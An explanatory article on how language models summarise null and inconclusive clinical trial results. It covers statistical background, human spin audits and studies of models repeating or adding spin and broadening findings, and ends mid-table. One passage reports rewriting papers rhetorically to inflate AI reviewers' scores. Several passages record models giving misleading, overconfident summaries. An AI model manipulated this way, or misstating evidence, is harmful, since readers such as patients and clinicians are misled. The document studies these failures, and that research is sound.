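# How AI systems summarise null and inconclusive study results, and how to keep them from adding spin

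## What null and inconclusive results mean, and what spin is

Large language models, the software behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can condense a research paper into a few sentences for a doctor, a patient or another researcher. They make a characteristic error when a study finds no statistically significant difference between two treatments. Such a result often leaves open whether the treatments differ, which is hard to convey in a short summary. Readers may come away believing that the new treatment works, that it works as well as the old one, or that it is safe, when the data support none of these conclusions. Researchers who study medical publishing call this favourable distortion "spin". They first measured it in papers written by people, mostly reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance.

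### Primary outcomes, p-values and confidence intervals

Trial investigators measure many things, such as deaths, relapses, pain scores and side effects. Before the trial starts, they name one of these as the primary outcome, the main test of the treatment, and use it to decide how many patients to include. The others are secondary outcomes. They have to choose the primary outcome in advance because chance alone produces differences between groups, and an investigator free to choose afterwards could usually find an outcome that looked good.

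The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one in the trial if the two treatments are equally effective, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis. By convention, investigators call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A larger p-value means that they cannot reject the null hypothesis. This is not evidence that the null hypothesis is true, though it is easily mistaken for it. As Axelsson (2025) explains in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, a trial with too few patients to detect a real difference will also tend to end with a p-value above 0.05.

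A confidence interval gives more information. It is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. The interval is usually given at 95%, which means that if the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true effect. For an outcome that either happens or does not, investigators often express the effect as a risk ratio, which is the proportion of patients with the event in the treated group divided by the proportion in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.80 means the risk is a fifth lower in the treated group. If the 95% interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant, apart from small differences between methods of calculation. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many patients.

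### When a null result is informative

A null result is one in which the test found no statistically significant difference. To learn anything further from it, a reader needs a second number, the smallest effect that would matter to patients. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, a single-author preprint, builds a classification on this comparison. For deaths in a heart trial he suggests that a hazard ratio of 0.80 might be the smallest benefit worth having and 1.25 the smallest harm worth worrying about. (A hazard ratio resembles a risk ratio but also takes account of when the events happen.)

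He then describes three hypothetical trials, each with a p-value above 0.05. With 400 patients, the hazard ratio is 0.78 and the interval runs from 0.52 to 1.18, so the treatment might cut events by nearly half or raise them by 18%. With 8,000 patients, the ratio is 0.95 and the interval runs from 0.87 to 1.04. With 12,000, the ratio is 0.98 and the interval runs from 0.93 to 1.03. Authors could report all three results as "no significant difference", but the 400-patient result is inconclusive because its interval includes effects large enough to matter. The intervals from the two larger trials exclude such effects, so those trials provide evidence of no important effect.

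Tanboga divides the informative results into "negative" trials, whose intervals exclude an important benefit but not an important harm, and "neutral" trials, whose intervals exclude both. The distinction is sound, but his own example doesn't follow it. He calls the 8,000-patient trial negative, although its upper limit of 1.04 is well below 1.25, the threshold for important harm. The earlier authorities he compares also use these words inconsistently, which is a good reason for a summary to give the interval and not rely on a label.

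Some null results are informative. In *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023) calculated likelihood ratios for null primary outcomes, which measure how much better the data fit the hypothesis of no effect than the benefit the investigators had predicted. A large proportion of the trials strongly supported no effect. The likelihood ratios correlated only weakly with the p-values (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation), so a reader who knows only that p was above 0.05 has little idea whether a result supports no effect or is inconclusive.

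Authors often treat an inconclusive result as evidence that a treatment does not work. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 94 trial reports and 120 treatment comparisons. For 54.2% of the comparisons, the stated conclusion was that the treatment had no benefit. Although 84% of the reports gave both confidence intervals and p-values, only 3 of the 94 mentioned uncertainty in their conclusions. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* describes a similar problem in ten psychology journals, where about 81% of the articles that discussed a nonsignificant effect may have interpreted it as no effect. This error is not spin when it makes a treatment look worse than the data warrant, but a summary that replaces an unsupported "works" with "does not work" still makes an unsupported claim.

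Investigators who want to show that two treatments are similar need a different design. In an equivalence trial, they set a margin in advance, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin in both directions. In a non-inferiority trial, they ask whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one, so only the end of the interval that favours the standard treatment has to stay within the margin. A new treatment can therefore be non-inferior and still be statistically significantly worse than the standard one, if the difference is small.

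The conclusion of such a trial depends largely on the margin, and there is no mechanical rule for choosing it. Axelsson describes a common guideline that starts from the standard treatment's pooled advantage over placebo in earlier trials. The margin should be no more than half the lower end of that estimate's confidence interval. If the lower end is 5 points, the new treatment may be at most 2.5 points worse than the standard one. This is meant to stop a treatment that is hardly better than placebo from passing as "non-inferior". Even with a careful margin, sloppy delivery of both treatments tends to hide real differences between them, which makes equivalence easier to claim and superiority harder. Small losses also accumulate across trials, so if C is non-inferior to B, and B to A, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin.

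### An example trial

In an invented trial, investigators randomly assign 200 patients to a new drug and 200 to the standard drug. The primary outcome is relapse within a year. In the protocol, the investigators set a relative change of 15% as the smallest that would matter, which corresponds to risk ratios of 0.85 and 1.15. One of the eight secondary outcomes, a fatigue score, is significantly better with the new drug.

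| Outcome | New drug | Standard drug | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse (primary) | 40 of 200 | 48 of 200 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.21 |
| Serious adverse events | 6 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 2.0 | 0.51 to 7.89 |
| Fatigue score (secondary) | better, p = 0.03 | | | |

The arithmetic for relapse is short. The risk ratio is (40/200) ÷ (48/200) = 0.83. The uncertainty of its natural logarithm, the standard error, is

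√(1/40 − 1/200 + 1/48 − 1/200) = 0.189,

and the interval is exp(ln 0.833 ± 1.96 × 0.189), or 0.58 to 1.21. The p-value is about 0.33. If the drugs were identical, roughly one trial in three of this size would show a gap at least as wide as the one between 40 and 48.

The result therefore does not support the claim that "the new drug works", if "works" means that it prevents more relapses than the standard drug. The estimate favours the new drug, with four fewer relapses per hundred patients, but the data are also compatible with 21% more relapses. The fatigue score does not support the claim either. If the drug had no true effect on any of eight independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would reach p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁸, about 34%. The improvement in fatigue may be real, and someone should test it again, but it cannot replace the outcome that the investigators chose.

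"Works as well as the standard drug" sounds more modest, but the result doesn't support it either, for a different reason. Equivalence would require the whole interval to lie between 0.85 and 1.15, and the interval extends past both limits. The trial doesn't establish non-inferiority either, because the interval's upper end, 1.21, is above 1.15. The margin has to be set before the results are known; if the investigators had chosen 1.25 afterwards, they could have claimed non-inferiority from the same interval. A trial would need around 2,800 patients to support equivalence at 15%, and even then only if the observed ratio were almost exactly 1.

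The claim that the new drug "is safe" is the weakest. Nine serious adverse events among 400 patients are too few for a useful comparison, and the interval runs from half as many events on the new drug to nearly eight times as many. An author could truthfully write "no significant difference in serious adverse events", and many readers would find that reassuring.

Even seeing no events at all would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true rate of some harm is r, the probability of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no events in 150 patients, the true rate could still be about 3/150, or 2%, which is higher than the 1.5% rate of serious adverse events on the standard drug in the example trial.

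A faithful summary of the trial could read as follows:

> In a trial of 400 patients, 20% of those on the new drug relapsed within a year, against 24% on the standard drug. This difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 42% fewer relapses on the new drug to 21% more, so the trial does not settle whether the new drug is better, worse or about the same. There were too few serious adverse events (6 against 3) to compare safety. Fatigue was better with the new drug, but this was one of eight secondary outcomes and needs confirmation.

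A one-sentence summary should cover the primary outcome and report that the trial was too small to show whether the new drug prevents relapses better or worse than the standard one.

### Spin in papers written by people

Most later researchers adopted the definition of spin given by Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*. They defined it as any reporting strategy, whatever the motive, that presents the experimental treatment as beneficial despite a null primary outcome, or that draws the reader's attention away from the null outcome. Because the definition doesn't depend on motive, an auditor can identify spin by comparing a conclusion with a results table, without having to work out what the author intended, and the term can also apply to text produced by software. In a broader sense,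 spin is reporting that makes a result look more favourable than the data support.

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues, in *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses*, sorted 39 types of spin into three groups. They worked on systematic reviews, which collect and often pool all the trials on a question, but two thirds of the types can occur in other designs as well, and the groups fit the example trial without difficulty:

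- Misleading reporting is incomplete or inadequate presentation of methods or results. An abstract that gave the fatigue score and left out relapse would belong here.
- Misleading interpretation is a reading of the results that could mislead. Calling the new drug safe on the strength of 6 events against 3 is a case.
- Inappropriate extrapolation stretches a result beyond what the investigators studied, for instance from a better fatigue score to a general improvement of the disease, or from one drug to its whole class.

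A published review compared albumin with crystalloids, two kinds of intravenous fluid for seriously ill patients, and its authors concluded that "albumin is a safe treatment". But the pooled relative risk of death was 1.11, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.28, so the data were compatible with 28% more deaths with albumin. For patients with burns, the estimate was 1.76 and the interval reached 2.78. Yavchitz and colleagues asked 122 members of the Cochrane Collaboration, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, to rank 21 types of spin in abstracts by how likely each was to distort a reader's understanding. Unsupported recommendations for practice came first, followed by misleading titles, selective reporting of efficacy, and claims of safety based on wide intervals, like the one about albumin. The ranking reflects expert opinion, and the survey did not measure what readers believed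 after reading.

Spin is common in reports of trials with null primary outcomes. Boutron and colleagues (2010) screened 616 trial reports published in December 2006 and found 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome with a null result and met their other criteria. The abstract's conclusion contained spin in 58.3% of these reports (95% interval 46.1% to 69.8%), and the title did in 18%. The proportion has been similar in other specialties and later years. Won, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin*, found spin in 56.4% of 78 acupuncture trials with null primary outcomes. The most common form of spin in those trials was to claim efficacy without taking the primary result into account.

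Claims of equivalence are worth counting separately, because they sound cautious and readers may not suspect them. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) counted them in six high-impact journals, and *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* (Hamdan, Niewchas and colleagues, 2025) did the same for allergy and immunology. The most recent audit, *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026), covers a bone marrow cancer and includes trials with significant results. *Deficient Reporting and Interpretation of Non-Inferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in HIV Patients* (Hernandez, Pasupuleti and colleagues, 2013) looked at trials that were designed to show non-inferiority but did not.

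| Audit | Trials | With spin | Unsupported claims of equivalence or non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 93 with a null primary outcome, 2015–2017 | 57% of abstracts | 9 abstract conclusions (10%) |
| Hamdan and colleagues | 66 with a null primary outcome, 2010–2023 | 53% of titles or abstracts | 2 of 84 instances of spin |
| Singstock and colleagues | 71 with any result, enrolling from 2015 | 35% overall; 14 of 22 with a null primary outcome | 5 trials (7%) |
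| Hernandez and colleagues | 16 that did not establish non-inferiority, up to 2011 | 11 trials (69%) | the same 11 trials |

Whether authors falsely claim equivalence seems to depend a good deal on what the trial was designed to show. In trials meant to show that a new treatment was better, only a minority do so. More often, they emphasise a favourable secondary outcome or describe a null result as "encouraging" or as a trend. But most authors of trials meant to show similarity claimed it even though the results hadn't shown it. The HIV figure comes from only sixteen older trials, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but the pattern fits Axelsson's warning that spin is an especially pronounced threat when equivalence and non-inferiority trials are inconclusive.

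All these percentages depend partly on subjective judgement. The two readers in Hamdan and colleagues' audit reached a kappa of 0.67, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect. The percentages also combine mild and serious cases. When Khan and colleagues graded 93 abstract conclusions by severity, they found high spin in only 5 and low spin in 30. High spin meant that the conclusion did not mention the null outcome, express uncertainty or call for further trials.

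Spin about harms has had less attention, as Qureshi, Naaman and colleagues (2024) point out in a framework for identifying and correcting it. Khan and colleagues found only two abstract conclusions that used a null result to rule out an adverse event. Failing to mention harms is probably more common. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* found that 90% of the abstracts it audited did not mention adverse events. Someone summarising such an abstract has no safety information to report.

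### What spin does to readers

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (Boutron, Altman and colleagues, 2014) tested whether spun wording changes what trained readers think. According to the James Lind Library's entry on Boutron and colleagues, a 2017 methodological review found no earlier randomised trial of this question. The researchers selected published cancer trials with a null primary outcome and spin in the abstract's conclusion, and prepared a second version of each abstract without the spin. A web-based system randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, 150 in the original version and 150 in the rewritten one. The clinicians were experienced in writing trial reports, conducting trials and reviewing research grants, and they did not know the study's hypothesis.

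The main question was "do you think treatment A would be beneficial to patients?", with answers from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The average was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35). Readers of the spun versions were also more interested in seeing the full article (by 0.77 points). They rated the trial as less rigorous (by 0.59), which may mean that some of them noticed a problem.

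By the standards set out above, the experiment gives good evidence that spin shifts judgement, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift precisely. The interval excludes zero but runs from a trivial effect to a fairly substantial one, and both groups remained sceptical on average. The clinicians' interest in a further trial of the treatment did not differ significantly between the groups (4.8 against 4.2, p = 0.061). However, the gap of 0.64 is almost as large as the gap in perceived benefit, so this result does not show that spin leaves readers' interest in further research unchanged.

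### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. Suppose the investigators of the example trial had ended their abstract with "The new drug was well tolerated and significantly reduced fatigue, with a trend towards fewer relapses." A summariser who sees only the abstract might write that the drug reduces fatigue, is well tolerated and may prevent relapses. Each of these claims has a counterpart in the abstract, so checking the summary against it would turn up few errors. The summary would still mislead readers about the primary outcome and about safety, because the abstract does. This problem can arise whenever a language model summarises from an abstract alone, and researchers have tested how models respond to abstracts that contain spin.

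A summary can also be accurate without being faithful to its source. A summariser with access to the full results might write that the trial was inconclusive about relapse. That would be true, but nothing in the spun sentence supports it, since the abstract's conclusion gives no interval or event counts. A strict faithfulness check would mark down the more accurate summary.

Working from the full paper helps because it contains the numbers, but it can contain spin too. Khan and colleagues found spin in the main text of 67% of the trials they examined, a higher share than in the abstracts. A full report of the example trial could give the interval of 0.58 to 1.21 in a table and still describe a promising reduction in relapses in the discussion. A summary that repeats the discussion's claim would then contradict the table. To catch this error, a checker has to decide which part of the paper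 counts as the evidence. For a trial, that is the result for the primary outcome and its confidence interval.

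## How spin in an abstract carries over into a model's summary

Copyright and paywalls sometimes leave a language model with only the abstract of a paper. If that abstract contains spin, the model may discount it or repeat it in its summary. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of this. It tested 22 models, nearly all released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven models with extra training on medical text. Developers have since replaced most of these, so the results describe an earlier generation.

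### Detecting spin and rating the treatment

Yun and colleagues used the 30 pairs of spun and rewritten cancer abstracts from *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, so they could compare the models' ratings with those of the 300 clinicians.

The first task tested whether models could detect spin. The prompt defined spin, gave the example of emphasising a secondary outcome, and asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the abstract contained any. Average accuracy was 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.97, while a few models scored exactly 0.5 because they gave the same answer for every abstract. A model also achieved high accuracy on other material in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, classifying 60 reference abstracts with 95.8% accuracy.

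In the second task, which tested interpretation, the models answered the same five questions as the clinicians, on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions covered the treatment's benefit, the study's rigour and importance, and interest in reading the full article or running another trial. The models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher on average for the spun abstracts than for the rewritten ones, compared with a gap of 0.71 points for the clinicians.

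The clinicians' figure is imprecise, but not enough to explain the difference between clinicians and models. The gaps for individual models ranged from 1.24 to 6.05, and 21 of the 22 were above 1.35, the upper end of the clinicians' interval. Training models on medical text made little difference. The average gap, calculated from the published scores, was 3.4 for the seven biomedical models, 3.1 for the seven proprietary general models and 3.6 for the eight general models with openly available weights.

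One pair of abstracts shows how such a gap arises. The trial tested whether adding "intervention A" to colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, would find more precancerous changes. According to the rewritten abstract, doctors found them in 238 of 1,090 women (21.8%) with the combined method and 218 of 1,096 (19.9%) with colposcopy alone (p = 0.143). It concludes that the combination was not more effective.

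The passage that Yun and colleagues print from the original abstract leaves out this overall comparison. It gives the result for women whose earlier smear test was only mildly abnormal, 14.4% against 11.4%, and the study's authors conclude that the combination provides a "clinically meaningful increase" in detection for these women. The p-value for this subgroup was 0.035, but it came from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the hoped-for direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. GPT-4o Mini rated the treatment's benefit 7 out of 10 after reading the original abstract and 3 after reading the rewritten one.

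### What happens in plain-language summaries

In the third task, all 22 models rewrote the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could follow. Three of them (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the biomedical model OpenBioLLM 70B) then answered the clinicians' questions from the summaries alone. They rated the treatment as more beneficial when the summary came from a spun abstract, by 2.47 to 4.32 points depending on the judging model.

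When the same three models rated the original abstracts, their gaps were between 2.50 and 4.40. The two ranges are almost identical, which suggests that simplifying an abstract removed very little of its spin.

In the printed examples, spin carries over mainly through emphasis. OpenBioLLM 70B summarised two versions of the abstract, with and without spin, for a trial of 359 patients with brain tumours. Both summaries report that the treatment did not lengthen survival or independence but did improve control of the tumours in the brain. The summary of the spun version ends with this benefit, while the other ends with the finding that the treatment was no better than observation for most outcomes. Someone checking the two summaries sentence by sentence would find much the same facts in each.

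In a less subtle example, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised a spun abstract about leukaemia. It wrote that survival was about the same in both groups, and then that "using Treatment A itself was a good thing for survival". Its two summaries of this trial also describe different comparisons. In one, every patient received standard treatment and some also received treatment A; in the other, patients received either standard treatment or treatment A. At least one summary must be wrong, and spin does not obviously explain the mistake, so some of the difference between the judges' ratings may come from ordinary summarising errors.

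No lay readers took part, although such summaries are written for them. The summaries were judged by models that had proved easily influenced by spin, so the ratings may reflect small differences in wording that a patient would overlook, or fail to reflect differences that a patient would notice. Yun and colleagues also could not tell whether models amplify spin beyond what the abstract contains. To find out, researchers would need ratings of both the abstracts and the summaries from readers who are not easily influenced by spin, or a test of whether models add spin when they summarise a neutral abstract.

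### Recognising spin without resisting it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified spin almost perfectly but still rated treatments 2.50 points higher when their abstracts were spun. The other five models with detection accuracy above 0.80 were also generally more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. A good score on a detection test is therefore poor evidence that a model will summarise spun abstracts well.

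The prompts partly explain this. The detection prompt defined spin and asked the model to apply the definition, while the rating prompt didn't mention spin and asked only for a number. A model that can compare a conclusion with the results may not do so when the task doesn't call for it.

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt, all of which told the model to be more sceptical of an abstract with spin:

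- They added the correct label, stating whether the abstract contained spin.
- They added the model's own label, taken from its answer in the detection task.
- They asked the model to detect spin first and then give its rating in the same answer.

The table shows the gap in perceived benefit between spun and rewritten abstracts for a selection of models.

| Model | Original prompt | Correct label | Own label | Detect, then rate |
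|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B (biomedical) | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B (biomedical) | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

Even with a correct label and an instruction to be sceptical, the models' average gap was 1.94, nearly three times the clinicians'. The label removed only about half of the difference between their gap and the clinicians', so failure to recognise spin cannot be the only cause. The label had almost no effect on Llama 3 Instruct 70B.

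Having the model detect spin before giving its rating worked better, although it had only its own judgement to rely on. Yun and colleagues compare this to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Pasting the model's own label into the prompt helped much less, even though the verdict was in the model's context when it gave its rating in both cases. The two prompts differ in wording and layout as well as in whether the model writes the verdict or is given it, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

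The combined prompt may also have reduced the gap by making some models more sceptical of everything, since scores that are all low cannot differ by much. The gap shrank even for models that were poor at detecting spin, which would be odd if accurate detection caused the improvement. AlpaCare 7B over-corrected, rating treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract was spun. Its negative score also makes the average gap look smaller than it would if over-correction counted as an error of the same size, in which case the average would be 1.27. GPT-4o Mini's ratings for the colposcopy abstracts moved from 7 and 3 to 4 and 2, but the smaller gap doesn't establish that 4 is the right rating.

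Detecting spin before interpreting the results is the most practical of the three for someone building a summarising tool, because nobody will have labelled the abstracts in advance. However, Yun and colleagues tested these prompts on numerical ratings and did not test whether they improve summaries. A prompt also can't supply missing data. It might lead a model to discount the "trend towards fewer relapses" in the example trial's spun abstract, but the model could not report an interval that the abstract leaves out.

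### How much of the gap is due to spin

Ideally, the two versions of an abstract would contain the same information and differ only in presentation. But some of the rewritten abstracts add results that the spun versions omit, as the printed colposcopy passages show. A reader who sees only a favourable subgroup result has more reason to expect a benefit than one who also sees the overall result. Part of the difference in the models' responses to the two versions may therefore be warranted.

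The colposcopy rewrite also overstates its result, in the opposite direction from the spin. It concludes that the combined method "was not more effective", but its counts give a ratio of detection rates of 1.10, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.29, so the data are compatible with 29% more detections. A model that rates the method very low after reading this conclusion may be following the overstatement. When a rewrite ends like this, the difference between the model's ratings for the spun and rewritten abstracts is larger than the difference between the spun reading and a defensible one.

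These flaws make the 3.38 less reliable as a measure of error, but they matter less for the comparison with clinicians, who read the same pairs and shifted their ratings by only 0.71. The lack of an overall result may have made some clinicians suspicious, which would fit their lower ratings for rigour.

Clinicians with research experience are a demanding comparison group, and lay readers respond more strongly to spin. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) tested patients and caregivers in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news stories*. For stories about late-stage randomised trials, the average benefit rating was 7.2 with spin and 4.9 without, a difference of 2.3 points (95% interval 1.4 to 3.2). The difference was 1.8 for stories about early trials in people and 1.7 for stories about pre-clinical studies. News stories are not abstracts, so these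 numbers can't be compared directly with the models' 3.38, but it is safer to read Yun and colleagues' finding that models are more susceptible than "humans" as a comparison with experts.

Thirty pairs from one specialty is also a small sample. Yun and colleagues therefore built a second set from abstracts that earlier auditors had marked as spun in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. They kept 150 and had GPT-4o write the neutral versions, following the instructions that the human rewriters had received. The results were weaker:

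| Measure | 30 cancer pairs | 150 semi-synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection accuracy | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gap in perceived benefit, original prompt | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| With the correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| With the model's own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Gap after simplification, by judging model | 2.47 to 4.32 | 0.80 to 1.70 |

The effect is in the same direction, so the original finding is unlikely to be peculiar to cancer trials. The smaller gap is harder to interpret. Yun and colleagues suggest that it shrank because a model, GPT-4o, wrote the neutral versions. If GPT-4o left some of the spin in, the two versions would be more alike and the gap would shrink even if the models were just as susceptible to spin. No clinicians rated these abstracts, so we can't compare the models' gap with a human one.

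The model's own label helped little because it was often wrong, with an accuracy of 0.60, not far above chance. Asking the model to detect spin before interpreting an abstract still helped on this set, but less than it had with the cancer abstracts and less than giving it the correct label did. The large improvement on the cancer pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well the prompt would work elsewhere.

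### Confident abstracts and cautious discussions

An abstract can mislead a model even when an auditor would find no spin in it, if the authors state the main finding more firmly there than in the rest of the paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for this difference in eight journals from the publisher MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. He gave the full text of each article to GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, which rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles had all three scores.

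In six of the eight journals, the model rated the claim weakest in the discussion. The claim was strongest sometimes in the conclusion and sometimes in the abstract, as it was in the journal *Healthcare*. In the humanities and social science journals, the ratings differed little between sections. Thelwall infers that a model relying on abstracts may express too much certainty about a finding.

This is a plausible risk, but he didn't test it directly. GPT-OSS 120B was given the whole article and did not write any summaries, so the experiment can't show whether a summary based on the abstract would be more confident than one based on the full text. He also did not compare the model's ratings with human ones, arguing that the model's own reading of certainty matters when it passes information on. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it leaves open whether the abstracts were too confident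 or the discussions too cautious. Authors usually put their caveats in the discussion, so some difference would exist even in a carefully written paper.

The conclusion section was often worded at least as confidently as the abstract, so a summarising tool that reads only these two sections would miss the paper's most cautious account of the result.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Yun and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. A repeat would take only 300 short queries per model, five for each of 60 abstracts. It would also be worth letting the models explain their ratings, which the original prompt forbade, because many newer models can work through a problem before they answer.

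Some of the same researchers ran the nearest follow-up in medicine. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) kept the trial abstracts fixed and varied the patient's question, for example from "Does X work for Y?" to "Does X not work for Y?". They tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain under the treatment.

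When the researchers asked the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed in direction 76.2% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, agreement fell to 72.0%, with a drop for every model. The odds of agreement were about a fifth lower. Pressing the point over several turns of conversation made the answers more inconsistent. The effect of a single question was small compared with the background inconsistency, since almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question stayed the same. This inconsistency matters for null results because "the same" means there is evidence of no important effect, while "uncertain" means the result is inconclusive. The experiment varied the question but not the source, so it cannot show whether these models resist spin in an abstract.

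Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, did vary the source text, and they used more recent models. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 machine-learning papers submitted to a 2026 conference, shifting six features of style in opposite directions. For one feature, evidence framing, the rewriter put more or less emphasis on favourable comparisons while trying to keep the reported values the same. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then reviewed the papers.

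The boldness of novelty claims and the framing of evidence had the two largest effects. Emphasising favourable comparisons raised the overall score by 0.29 points on average and by up to 0.93, while playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Averaged over all six features, one reviewer, GPT-5.5, scored the toned-down papers about the same as the originals, while another, Claude Sonnet 5, scored them about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower.

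This is fairly good evidence that some 2026 models still respond to how authors present a result. It is weaker evidence about medical summaries, because the reviewers were grading machine-learning papers. The rewriters could also change captions, tables and the interpretation of results, so some rewrites may have changed the substance as well. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reviews similar experiments and cautions against extending their findings to the rest of science, because most used conference papers from machine learning and related fields and the effects vary by model.

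*Faithful by Design* (2026) comes closer to the task because it examines clinical trial summaries that models wrote for different audiences. One annotator scored 51 pairs of summaries from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries scored 2.71 on selective reporting, which the paper interprets as a tendency to present results favourably, although the score is close to the top of the scale. Claims with no support in the source were a much bigger problem, with a score of 1.55. These scores are provisional because they come from a single annotator, but they suggest that a model can add unsupported claims as well as repeat spin from the source.

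## How models broaden findings that the source stated carefully

A model can overstate a finding even when the abstract contains no spin. Careful authors limit their conclusions to the patients they studied, but a small change of grammar can remove that limit, as when "patients on the drug had fewer relapses" becomes "the drug reduces relapses". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured how often models make such changes by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Four of the models were in wide use in January 2024. They tested the other six, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek, in March 2025.

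### Three shifts and a score

Of the summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts, 100 from leading medical journals and 100 from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 were of full-length reports of clinical studies. Two coders read the conclusions in each original and each summary, looking for three shifts:

- A generic replaces a claim about particular people or a stated proportion. "Three fifths of the patients slept better" becomes "the drug improves sleep".
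- The present tense replaces the past. "The treatment lowered blood pressure" describes a sample, while "the treatment lowers blood pressure" extends the result to the here and now.
- A recommendation replaces a description. A finding that patients benefited from a therapy becomes advice to prescribe it.

The coders called a text "generalised" if it contained at least one generic, present-tense or action-guiding conclusion, and "restricted" if it contained none. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. This was higher than in Hamdan and colleagues' audit of spin, which is unsurprising because tense is easier to judge than emphasis.

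The overgeneralisation score is the percentage of a model's summaries that contain a generalised conclusion, minus the percentage of the original abstracts that do. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. When the researchers simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise them, 65 of its 100 summaries did, so its score is 65 − 20 = 45%.

This figure is the number of abstracts broadened minus the number narrowed. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 restricted abstracts and narrowed 3 generalised ones, which again gives 45. A score near zero can therefore hide errors that cancel out. For example, Claude 2 broadened 10 of the 200 abstracts and narrowed 13.

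The score also depends on how many of the original abstracts already contain a generic, because those can't count as broadened. That left only 80 medical abstracts that ChatGPT-4o could broaden, and it broadened 60% of them. In the multidisciplinary journals, 88 of the 100 abstracts were already generalised, which is mostly why GPT-4 Turbo scored 30% on the medical abstracts but only 16.5% on the full set.

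Models added generics most often and recommendations least often. With the simple request, GPT-4 Turbo added a generic in 51 of its 200 summaries and a recommendation in 5. In 7 others, it left out a recommendation that the source had made.

### Differences between models

The table gives each model's score on the 100 medical abstracts under each prompt. The step-by-step prompt included an instruction to take a deep breath and work through the problem, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

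| Model | Simple request | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | −1% | not tested | not tested |
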